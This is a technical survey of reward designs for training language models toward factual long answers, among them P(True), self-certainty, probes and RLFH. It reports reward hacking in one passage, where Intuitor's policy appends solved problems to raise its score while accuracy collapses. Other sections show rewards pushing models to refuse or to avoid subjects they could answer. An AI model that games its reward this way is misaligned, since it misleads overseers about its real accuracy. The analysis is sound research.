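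Larger models do better on average, but not uniformly. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant (2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, while several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a calibrated guesser. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, word lookup and things nobody can know, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a model would judge biographical facts.

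### From five scores to one reward

The simplest way to turn claim scores into a reward is to average them. Suppose the policy writes that Alan Turing was born in London, studied at King's College, Cambridge, earned a doctorate at Princeton in 1936, and designed the Colossus computer at Bletchley Park. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Claim | True? | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Turing was born in London | Yes | 0.90 |
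| Turing studied at King's College, Cambridge | Yes | 0.95 |
| Turing took a doctorate at Princeton | Yes | 0.85 |
| Turing received the doctorate in 1936 | No, in 1938 | 0.35 |
| Turing designed Colossus | No, Tommy Flowers did | 0.90 |

The scores add up to 3.95, so the reward is 0.79, while the factual precision is 3 out of 5, or 0.60. If the judge were well calibrated on claims like these, the two numbers would agree on average. Suppose the same group of samples contains three variants of this answer.

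| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.79 | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Leaves out the 1936 date | 0.90 | +0.08 | 0.75 |
| Leaves out Colossus | 0.76 | −0.06 | 0.75 |
| Gives the date as 1938, which scores 0.55 | 0.83 | +0.01 | 0.80 |

The update works as intended on the date, to which the model gave low confidence. But it discourages the answer that omits Colossus, because leaving out that confident error loses the 0.90 it would have scored. The update barely changes the probability of the most accurate answer, because the model's confidence in 1938 is only about one half.

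Like factual precision, the mean rises when an answer leaves out weak claims, which here include true claims that the model is unsure about.

### Counting how often the model repeats a fact

Another way to score a claim is to ask the model about it many times. A program turns the claim into a question, such as "In which year did Turing receive his doctorate?", and the model answers it perhaps 20 times with some randomness. The program then groups answers that mean the same. If 12 answers give 1938, 5 give 1936 and 3 give other years, the claim "1938" scores 12/20, or 0.60, and "1936" scores 0.25. FactTune, an offline method from 2023, used scores of this kind for training.

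Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer works well in mathematics. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. It solved 82.0% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 82.6% for a model trained on the true answers. The method is less suited to factual claims, because a false fact that appears often in the training text can easily become the most frequent answer, whereas arithmetic mistakes tend to scatter over many wrong results.

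Counting also takes more compute than P(True). At 20 samples per claim, an answer with 30 claims needs 600 extra generations, plus a step that decides which answers match, while P(True) needs 30 short calls. Counting also measures how often the model generates a claim, so a fact that it rarely generates gets a low score even if it would label the fact true when asked.

Kadavath and colleagues showed a model five of its own answers to a question before asking whether a particular one was true. This significantly improved its judgments of short answers and helped less with long ones. They also trained models to predict, before answering, the share of their sampled answers that would be right. Two models of about equal ability but different training data were each somewhat better at predicting their own success than the other's. The effect was small, but it is some reason to think that a policy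 has information about its own reliability that an outside judge of similar ability lacks.

### Certainty about the next word

Intuitor, the method of Zhao and colleagues, dispenses with claims altogether. Its reward, which they call self-certainty, measures how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate at each step of writing. A step produces one token, a word or piece of a word. U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and p is the model's own distribution at that step:

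self-certainty = average over all tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

The score is zero when the model assigns every token equal probability, and it grows as the distribution p moves away from uniform. The policy produces both the answers and the scores, and GRPO uses those scores to train the policy.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. Its score on GSM8K rose from 67.3% to 79.2%, compared with 82.6% after training on correct answers. On a programming test, its score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct answers gave no improvement. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, its score barely changed, from 37.7% to 37.9%. The paper does not test factual claims in long answers.

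There are reasons to doubt that the signal would carry over. Suppose the vocabulary consists of four years. A model that gives 1912 a probability of 0.70 and the other three 0.10 each has a self-certainty of 0.43. A model that gives 1911 and 1912 a probability of 0.485 each, and has nearly ruled out the other two, scores 1.08. Ruling out the rest of the vocabulary raises the score, while hesitation between two candidates, which a judge of birth years needs to detect, barely affects it. With a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, that hesitation affects the score even less.

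The average also includes every token, and in the sentence "Alan Turing was born in London in 1912" only one or two tokens carry the date. Most of the score comes from names, grammar and stock phrases. A sentence can therefore score high because its wording is predictable, even if the model has learned nothing about whether it is true, and a fact the model has learned well can score low because there are several ways to phrase it.

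The policy can exploit this kind of scoring. When Zhao and colleagues scored answers with a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The easy extra text raised the average certainty while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current policy prevented this, and after that training the scores separated right from wrong mathematics answers better than they did in a model trained on true answers. A policy writing biographies could raise its score in the same way by adding familiar, safe sentences, similar to the padding that Meta's team saw.

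### Recognising more than it states

The whole approach depends on models recognising facts they don't produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out*. They took about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, who made a product and which label an artist recorded for, and drew 1,000 answers to each from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added the correct answer if it never came up. Then they scored every candidate in several ways and counted the pairs in which a right answer ranked above a wrong one.

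The internal score came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The probe was trained on other questions, so it could not learn the test answers. The table shows one Gemma 2 9B case, the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
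|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Scoring answers by how often the model samples them would heavily favour BMW. P(True) gives a high score to "Volvo Buses", which the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts, but it scores two BMW answers about as highly, so it would make a poor reward here. The probe ranks all the candidates correctly, although it gives the right answers low scores.

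For all three models, P(True) beat the probability of writing an answer in every setting, and the probe beat P(True). The probe's average advantage over the best score that didn't use activations was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

This supports judging claims from the model's own knowledge, but it also limits what such judging can achieve. Reinforcement learning can only make an answer more likely if the policy sometimes writes it. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong, so even a perfect judge could at most teach the policy not to answer them. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct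 answer.

Larger models show a similar gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete it within its original passage, and as known if the model could answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step such models could not recall 25–33%. Models found it harder to produce a fact when asked in reverse, such as which band played its first show at a certain club rather than where that band played its first show, but no harder to pick it out in a multiple-choice question.

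That is good evidence that models can recognize facts they can't recall. It is weaker evidence for P(True) as a reward, because a multiple-choice question shows the right answer beside wrong ones, while a claim judge sees one statement and must decide whether to accept it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of this harder task, Qwen3-8B working from memory accepted nearly nine in ten unsupported claims. Calderon and colleagues also found that letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't state directly. So both the judge and the policy might do better if they reason before answering.

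### A probe as the reward

If a model's activations hold information that its answers don't reveal, a designer can use the activations to compute the policy's reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied this approach to Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the checkable claims in Gemma's long answers and used web search to decide which were false. The team then trained small probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce these labels. One probe finds the claims and another estimates whether each is a hallucination.

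When the second probe flags a claim, the policy gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Further probes rate the retraction or correction, and the reward is that rating multiplied by legibility and relevance scores from the original Gemma. The policy is therefore rewarded for how it handles a doubtful claim, not directly for the first draft. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy can't raise its score by changing its own activations.

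The complete system, which includes monitoring probes and keeps the best of 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting repairs into the answer while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the text more accurate, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. The trained model alone accounted for the other 10. It made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't reduce hallucinations simply by saying less. The 10% reduction is the right comparison for methods that produce a model to be used without a monitor.

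Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards with probes over the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. The probe monitor reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data, but on the trained policy's own text it caught only 56% of the hallucinations, and 85% of its alarms were correct. The evaluation used the same Gemini procedure that had produced the training labels, so it would not reveal systematic errors in Gemini's verdicts, although the team did audit examples by hand.

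Another comparison used either the probes or Gemma's ratings of its own repairs, from 1 to 10, to choose the best of 256 repairs. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. That fits what Gekhman and colleagues found, though only the probes had been trained on Gemini's verdicts.

This reward is similar to KLCF, Li and colleagues' method, in how it separates the judge from the evidence. Search determined the labels before training, and the scorer then works without search. The probes are too small to store many facts, so their scores for new claims depend mostly on information already in Gemma's activations.

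Prasad and colleagues' frozen scorer held up for the 360 steps of training, whereas Intuitor's failed. Their reward was probably harder to game because it rates the treatment of one particular claim and penalizes unreadable output, while self-certainty rises with any easy text. They acknowledge that longer training might change this. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also keeps its activation-based critic frozen, but rewards faithfulness to retrieved documents instead of factual recall.

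### Self-Alignment for Factuality

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024), Zhang, Peng and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent built the most complete early system around P(True). They used Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B as base models. For each prompt, the base model writes several answers. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims and writes a question for each claim. The base model then gives the P(True) of each claim as an answer to its question. The answer's score is the mean P(True) of its claims, as in the Turing example.

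Next, the highest-scoring answers become the preferred ones, and the rest become the rejected ones. If the top three of ten answers are preferred, pairing each with the seven rejected answers gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, minus any with tied scores. DPO then trains the model on these pairs for five epochs (passes through the data).

Early trials showed that plain P(True) was overconfident, so Zhang and colleagues added a stage that they call Self-Knowledge Tuning. The model answers about 82,000 questions, 49,862 of them based on Wikipedia and the others from a collection of multiple-choice tasks, several times each. A separate language model compares every answer with the reference answer. Each answer then becomes a training example for the judge, which should put "True" after a correct answer and "False" after a wrong one. The loss for one example is

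−log σ( log p(right verdict) − log p(wrong verdict) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the judge favours the right verdict more strongly. The team kept duplicate answers in the data, so a mistake that the model makes often appears often with the label "False". That should work directly against overconfidence in common errors.

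Tuning raised the judge's AUROC on all five multiple-choice tests the team tried. On common-sense questions, it rose from 79.8% to 84.7%. On medical exam questions, plain P(True) was close to chance at 52.8%, and tuning raised it only to 60.4%, so even the tuned judge is weak on some subjects.

The table shows the effect of the preference training on biographies, with facts counted per answer and FActScore as the measure of precision.

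| Model | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 7.7 | 16.9 | 30.7 |
| With plain P(True) | 6.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 |
| With the tuned judge | 8.5 | 13.5 | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5 |
| With plain P(True) | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7 |
| With the tuned judge | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5 |

FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, so its scores do not depend on the judge's knowledge. Plain P(True) raised precision by only 0.6 and 2.2 points, mostly by reducing the number of both correct and incorrect facts. The tuned judge raised it by 7.6 and 6.0 points. With Llama 2, the number of incorrect facts rose, but precision improved because the number of correct facts rose faster.

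Zhang and colleagues present the framework as needing no external knowledge. The judge uses none when it gives scores in the preference stage, but it was first tuned on tens of thousands of reference answers, and on biographies most of the gain came with that tuning. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, by contrast, P(True) without tuning raised Llama 2 from 28.9% to 43.2%, and tuning added only about one more point.

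They also tested agreement in place of P(True), preferring the answers that most resembled the model's other answers. On a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA, Llama 2 scored 39.0% before this training, the two agreement versions scored 42.3% and 43.8%, and the tuned judge scored 53.4%. The agreement versions had no comparable tuning on reference answers, so these results don't establish whether P(True) works better than agreement.

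### From offline to on-policy

All of this training was offline, so the judge never scored errors that appeared only as the policy changed. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues still called on-policy reinforcement learning for long factual answers an open problem.

KLCF was one of the first methods to train on-policy with a scorer that reads no documents. Li and colleagues reason that nobody can observe everything a model knows, only the claims it makes under some prompt. They therefore tie their reward to facts that the base model expresses and a check confirms. They prepare a checklist of these facts before training and use it alongside the scorer, which they call a truthfulness reward model. They describe this reward as a surrogate and keep retrieval for the final evaluation.

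Other recent work trains the policy to write its confidence into the text. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), LoVeC uses reinforcement learning to train a model to add a confidence score after each statement in a long answer. The same paper cautions that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this problem by having the model list claims with confidence estimates in its reasoning and allowing it to leave doubtful ones out of its answer. The estimates are trained against externally checked labels.

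*Only Say What You Know* takes a similar approach. VeriScore rates each step of the model's reasoning against search results, a threshold turns the rating into a "reliable" or "unreliable" mark, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer cautiously, based on the reliable steps. The policy learns to write both the marks and the rewritten answer. In a final on-policy stage, it generates its own text and is trained to match a stronger teacher model's probabilities at each token. For Qwen3-8B, the average F1@K over five benchmarks rose from 65.6% to 70.6%. The finished model rates its own reasoning without documents, having learned to do so from ratings based on search results.

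## The model as judge of retrieved passages

In RLFH (Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination), the policy judges its own claims against Wikipedia passages. Wen and colleagues, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, call this method self-alignment. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) uses the same term for it and observes that existing approaches largely depend on external knowledge.

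### From an answer to rewards on single words

Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles, and took passages from the April 2023 English Wikipedia. After the policy writes an answer, the same model responds to further prompts by extracting the claims, verifying them and rating how useful they are.

The policy splits the answer into sentences and lists the claims in each one, which gives finer-grained claims and makes them easier to locate in the text later. It then reads the retrieved passages for each claim and assigns one of five labels. The table shows the labels with example reward values from an earlier version of the paper.

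| Label | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The passages support the claim | +1 |
| Hedged correct | True, but worded with uncertainty | +0.5 |
| Vague | The passages don't settle it | −1 |
| Hedged wrong | False, but worded with uncertainty | −1.5 |
| Wrong | The passages contradict the claim | −2 |

The verification prompt printed in the paper offers only three of the five labels: Correct, Vague and Wrong. The earlier version of the paper partly explains the mismatch, since it has one long prompt with all five labels for GPT-4 and shorter prompts for open models, whose verification prompt has three. If the published runs used the printed prompt, the hedged labels were not used in training. In that prompt's worked example, the judge marks a cautious claim that one magazine "was likely started first" simply as Correct.

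The materials in the same example include both the Wikipedia text and the reference answer to the question. If the training runs did this too, the judge could check the central claim against the reference answer.

The policy also rates each claim's informativeness, from 5 for a claim that answers the question to 1 for a useless one. The rating affects the reward for truthfulness:

truthfulness reward = α × f(label) × |g(rating)|

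The function f turns the label into a number, g turns the rating into a weight, and α sets how much truthfulness counts overall. In the earlier version's example, g is 1.3 for a rating of 5, 1.0 for a rating of 2 and −0.1 for a rating of 1, so an error in the claim that answers the question is penalized thirteen times as heavily as the same error in a useless aside. Wen and colleagues weight claims this way because one central error tends to lead to further errors. Without the absolute value of g, a wrong and useless claim would earn a reward of −2 × −0.1 = +0.2.

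Each sentence also gets a reward for informativeness:

informativeness reward = β × log(μ + max(ε, sum of g over the sentence's claims))

Each additional useful claim in a sentence adds less reward than the one before. The constants ε and μ set a floor, so a sentence with no useful claims loses reward. This term is meant to stop the policy from refusing most questions or giving only brief answers.

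A string-matching algorithm then finds where each claim appears in the answer. In "Alan Turing was an American mathematician, born in 1911", the claims about his nationality and birth year end at "American" and "1911", so the penalties go on those words. The credit for the claim that he was a mathematician goes on "mathematician".

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that updates the policy, can use rewards placed this precisely. It trains an extra network to predict the reward still to come at each point in the answer, and makes a word more likely if the reward turns out higher than predicted. The penalty on "1911" counts against that word and, usually more weakly, the words leading up to it, but not against a correct claim about Bletchley Park in the next sentence.

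The earlier version of the paper, which trained Vicuna-7B with Mixtral-8x7B as the judge, measured how much this precision helps. The FActScore on HotpotQA was 63.9% with one reward for the whole answer, 64.5% with one per sentence and 65.5% with one per claim. The share of questions answered fell from 87% to 72% to 65%. Wen and colleagues think the 65% is understated because FActScore detects refusals by typical phrases, which their trained model also uses in cautious answers. Even so, the 1.6-point gain in FActScore is small next to the reported 22-point drop in questions answered.

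### How sure the model must be before a claim pays

Wen and colleagues chose different reward values for the two models in the published version. Qwen2.5-7B earns 0.45 for a correct claim and loses 1.7 for a wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B earns 0.2 and loses 2.2. Leaving a claim out earns nothing, so if the informativeness reward is set aside, a Qwen claim with probability p of being correct pays only when

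p × 0.45 > (1 − p) × 1.7

That requires p to be above 1.7/2.15, or about 79%. For Llama the threshold is 2.2/2.4, or about 92%. Both thresholds are calculated from the published values, and the weights α and |g| cancel out because they multiply both sides. The earlier version's example values of +1 and −2 would give a threshold of 67%.

Qwen also loses 1.0 for a vague claim, so a true claim lowers the reward when the search misses the evidence for it. If that happens to one true claim in five, a true claim earns 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.16 on average, and the threshold rises from 79% to 91%. Once the search misses more than 31% of true claims, even a claim certain to be true loses reward on average. This creates an incentive for the policy to avoid subjects that Wikipedia covers badly, including those it can answer accurately.

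Mistakes by the judge have a similar effect. With Llama's values, a claim that is certainly true loses reward on average if the judge labels it wrong more than about 8% of the time. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models decide whether a document supports a statement, using examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, which is both policy and judge in RLFH, had a macro F1 of 67.2. This is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements, and random guessing would score about 50. Llama-3.3-70B scored 78.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86.0. The benchmarks include legal and medical texts and statements that need several steps of inference, so the 8B model probably judges HotpotQA claims better than this, but it would have to do much better to stay under 8%.

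The informativeness reward lowers the thresholds because it gives credit for a useful claim whether or not the claim is true. For example, in the earlier version, the policy was asked whether *Veratrum* and *Leontopodium* are plant genera in the same family. It wrongly answered yes and still received a reward of 0.46. Later in training, it correctly put them in different families, added where each grows, and received 16.65. Rewards add up over the answer, so a long answer full of supported claims scores much higher than a short correct one.

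When the model can't answer a question, the rewards favor refusal. The policy had to name the television series with an episode called "Tina in the Sky with Diamonds", which is *Glee*. It answered *Breaking Bad*, with a writer, a director and an air date, and received a reward of −5.70. A shorter wrong answer, *The Crown*, received −2.07, and declining to answer received 0.

Neither the earlier five-label scheme nor the three-label one teaches the policy to express its uncertainty in words. Under the five-label version's example values, a claim with probability p of being correct gets an average reward of 3p − 2 if the model states it flatly and 2p − 1.5 if it hedges. Hedging is better only when p is below 0.5, where both averages are negative and the model does better to leave the claim out. With three labels, a hedged claim gets the same reward as a flat one if the judge follows the worked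 example.

Wen and colleagues also varied the reward values in the earlier version, and every gain in accuracy came with fewer claims per answer.

### What the trained models gained and stopped answering

The published version tests the two models on 256 held-out HotpotQA questions, 191 questions from another question-answering set, SQuADv2, and the FActScore biographies. Qwen2.5-72B runs the FActScore pipeline. The figures before each arrow are for the model before training.

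| Model and test | FActScore (%) | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 65.2 → 71.4 | 4.6 → 6.2 | 2.4 → 2.1 | 99 → 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuADv2 | 77.7 → 78.6 | 22.8 → 21.2 | 6.0 → 5.3 | 98 → 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biographies | 48.7 → 55.8 | 17.6 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 84 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.4 → 65.1 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 4.8 → 3.7 | 93 → 90 |
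| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuADv2 | 81.3 → 83.0 | 21.1 → 17.3 | 4.8 → 3.6 | 97 → 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biographies | 46.7 → 52.3 | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 | 73 → 59 |

The average score over the three tests rose from 0.639 to 0.686 for Llama and from 0.638 to 0.668 for Qwen. Wen and colleagues trained the same Llama model with an offline DPO method, and it reached 0.645. Training used only HotpotQA questions, but scores also rose on biographies, so the new behaviour carries over to a different kind of writing.

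Qwen's gain on biographies came with a large loss of coverage, from 73 answers per 100 prompts before training to 59 after. Since FActScore doesn't count refusals, some of the gain may come from dropping the hardest subjects. If the 14 newly refused biographies had averaged 23% precision before training, which is plausible for the people Qwen knew least about, dropping them would account for the whole rise from 46.7% to 52.3%. Refusing the worst subjects could also explain why incorrect facts per biography fell from 23.1 to 15.5. The earlier version found that the trained Vicuna tended to refuse questions on which it had previously done badly.

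Llama's score on biographies rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, and refusing more often can't explain all of that gain. Even if every newly refused biography had contained no correct facts, dropping them would have raised the score only to 51.8%. At least four of the seven points must come from better answers.

Oddly, Llama refused less than Qwen despite having a much higher threshold. A likely reason is that Llama's KL penalty was five times stronger, which kept it closer to its original behaviour. The informativeness reward may also have weighed more for Llama.

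The smaller gains could be noise. Qwen gained 1.7 points on HotpotQA, but if precision varies across answers with a standard deviation of about 0.35, an average over 256 questions has a standard error of about two points. The gains may also depend on the evaluation pipeline. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five methods, including Chen and colleagues' but not RLFH, and found that the choice of evidence source or LLM judge moved the scores more than any of the methods did. RLFH's gains of three to five points were measured with one evidence source and one judge, which belongs to the same model family as one of the two policies.

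### Changing the judge

A designer can replace the judge in RLFH without changing the rest of the method. The earlier version tested Vicuna-7B as the policy with six different judges, including a frozen copy of Vicuna-7B. The table shows those runs on HotpotQA. Its top two rows show the published version's runs, in which the current policy judges itself.

| Policy | Judge | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Prompts answered (%) | FActScore (%) |
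|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | The current policy | 6.2 | 2.1 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The current policy | 7.3 | 3.7 | 90 | 65.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | None (before training) | 7.4 | 6.3 | 91 | 56.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | Frozen copy | 4.2 | 2.0 | 80 | 69.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | 9.4 | 4.6 | 77 | 66.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 70B | 9.3 | 4.7 | 78 | 67.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | Falcon-30B | 5.1 | 3.2 | 78 | 65.2 |
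| Vicuna-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | 13.1 | 8.3 | 65 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 75 | 63.8 |

The top two rows can't be ranked against the Vicuna rows because both the policy and the evaluator differ (FActScore used GPT-4 for the Vicuna models). Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 70B are also somewhat related to the policy, since Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2.

Every judge led to an improvement of at least 6.9 points over the untrained model, and the five judges other than the frozen copy were within 3.4 points of one another. Differences that small are probably weak evidence of which model judges best. Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 70B gave almost identical results in every column, although Llama 2 70B is more than five times the size. This is consistent with the judge's task, which is mostly to read a passage and compare it with a claim. In the published version, Wen and colleagues report a similar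 comparison for Qwen2.5-7B, with the current policy, a frozen copy and unrelated models as judges, and most of those gaps are also small.

The frozen copy reached the highest score, but the policy trained with it wrote only 4.2 correct facts per answer, compared with 7.4 before training. The policy trained with Mixtral wrote three times as many correct facts and four times as many errors. So the choice of judge affected how much the policy wrote more than how accurate it was. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how finely each judge splits an answer into claims, how generously it rates informativeness and how well it checks facts against the passages. GPT-4 came last, but it used the single long prompt, which produces fewer claims per answer, so its rank doesn't show that it reads worse than a 7-billion-parameter model.

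Little here suggests that accuracy is a reason for a policy to judge itself. The case for self-judging is mostly practical, since a separate judge needs four to eight large GPUs of its own in the earlier set-up. Each update may also change how the current policy judges, a problem that a frozen copy avoids. Wen and colleagues warn that a model judging itself may validate its own errors. A passage that states the right birth year limits this risk if the judge follows it, but Huang and colleagues found that judges sometimes bring in facts that no passage contains.

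None of these runs can test own-knowledge scoring, because every judge in the table reads retrieved passages. A small model that knows nothing about *Leontopodium* can still use the passages to judge a claim about it correctly. The similar results for different judges show that several models can read Wikipedia well enough to train a policy. To test own-knowledge scoring, Wen and colleagues would have had to run the same judges on the same claims without the passages.

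## Gains and costs measured from the same starting model

How much a reward improves a model depends heavily on how well the model did before training. Li and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-14B with KLCF, which combines a checklist of verified facts with a scorer trained on Wikipedia verdicts. The share of supported claims in biographies rose by 14.4 points for the raw base model, 7.0 points for a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned to reason, and 3.9 points for the ordinary chat version. The chat version started at 61.1%, so the base model, which reached 61.2% after training, only matched the untrained chat version. The trained base model wrote much fuller answers, though, with a Recall@64 of 0.776 on LongFact against the chat version's 0.412.

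Ranking methods by their published gains partly ranks the models they started from. Fairer comparisons train the same starting model several times and change only the reward. The KLCF paper and a 2023 paper on offline training both do this to compare a retrieval-backed reward with one based on the model's own knowledge.

### FactTune's two kinds of label

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced FactTune in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. It uses DPO on pairs of answers in which one is more factual than the other. They sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions, then paired every answer with every other answer to the same prompt. They compared two ways of deciding which answer in a pair was better. One used FActScore with Wikipedia as evidence, and the other used a model's confidence with no documents.

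The confidence score is based on how often Llama 1 7B repeats an answer. Each claim gets the share of the most common answer, even if the claim itself gives a different one. In the earlier example of Turing's doctorate, a biography would get 0.60 for the date whether it gave 1938 or 1936. The score can therefore favour a response that sticks to topics on which the model is consistent, but not the right date over the wrong one. Llama 1 also supplied the confidence when the policy was Llama 2, so in that case the score came from an earlier model in the same family, not from the policy itself.

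The table shows the results on 59 held-out people and 50 held-out medical conditions. FActScore counted the correct and incorrect facts per answer.

| Starting model | Labels | Correct facts, biographies | Incorrect facts, biographies | Precision, biographies (%) | Precision, medical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | None | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8 | 63.0 |
| Llama 1 7B | FActScore | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2 | 70.7 |
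| Llama 1 7B | Confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5 | 78.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6 | 70.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | None | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | FActScore | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83.1 | 68.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Confidence | 20.9 | 4.8 | 81.2 | 64.5 |

On biographies, the confidence labels produced 75% to 88% of the precision gain from the FActScore labels. On medical questions they produced less than half of it for every model, and precision barely changed for two of the three. This fits the weak P(True) scores that Zhang and colleagues later found on medical exam questions. On biographies, the two non-chat models also produced fewer correct facts after training with the confidence labels, but more after training with the FActScore labels.

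The details of the method mattered about as much as the kind of label. When Tian and colleagues varied how they grouped the sampled answers and measured their spread, precision on biographies ranged from 77.8% to 84.0%. That range is wider than the gap between confidence and FActScore labels for any of the three models.

FActScore produced one set of training labels and also graded all the results, which favours the policy trained on its labels. Tian and colleagues partly tested for this bias by paying people to check answers against the relevant Wikipedia article. On biographies, the policy trained on FActScore labels gained 26 points by human grading and 25 by FActScore. On medical questions, it gained 18 points by human grading and 27 by FActScore, so FActScore overstated the medical gain by about half. Nobody checked the confidence-trained policy by hand, so the true gap between the two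 policies is unknown, though on medical questions it is probably smaller than the table suggests.

These 2023 results are for small models trained offline and are mainly of historical interest. They showed that training with a judge that had no access to documents could reduce a model's errors, but less reliably than training with claims checked against Wikipedia.

### Competing rewards on Qwen2.5-14B

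Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison with current training methods. They tested each policy on 500 FActScore biographies and on 250 prompts each from LongFact, Factory-Hard and LongWiki, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles. The first table covers the policies that started from the base model. In the "Scorer only" ablation, KLCF's trained scorer supplies the whole factual reward, without the checklist. All figures are percentages, and the recall target K is 32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact and Factory-Hard.

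| Reward, from the base model | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | Factory precision | Factory recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 43.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 61.4 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| FActScore | 54.8 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 31.8 | 25.3 |
| P(True) | 52.0 | 56.7 | 49.8 | 71.8 | 23.2 | 33.7 | 12.6 |
| KLCF | 61.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
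| KLCF, scorer only | 69.6 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 49.2 | 24.3 |

Although P(True) judges claims without reading any evidence, it beat the FActScore reward on precision in every test except the biographies, by 9.4 points on LongWiki and by 2 to 3 points on the other two. But it did so by writing much less. Its Recall@64 on LongFact was 23.2%, which is compatible with about 15 supported claims per answer, whereas a Recall@64 of 61.4% means at least 39 on average. GPT-4.1, which compared answers for factuality and comprehensiveness, preferred the P(True) policy's answers to the untrained base model's only 8.6% of the time.

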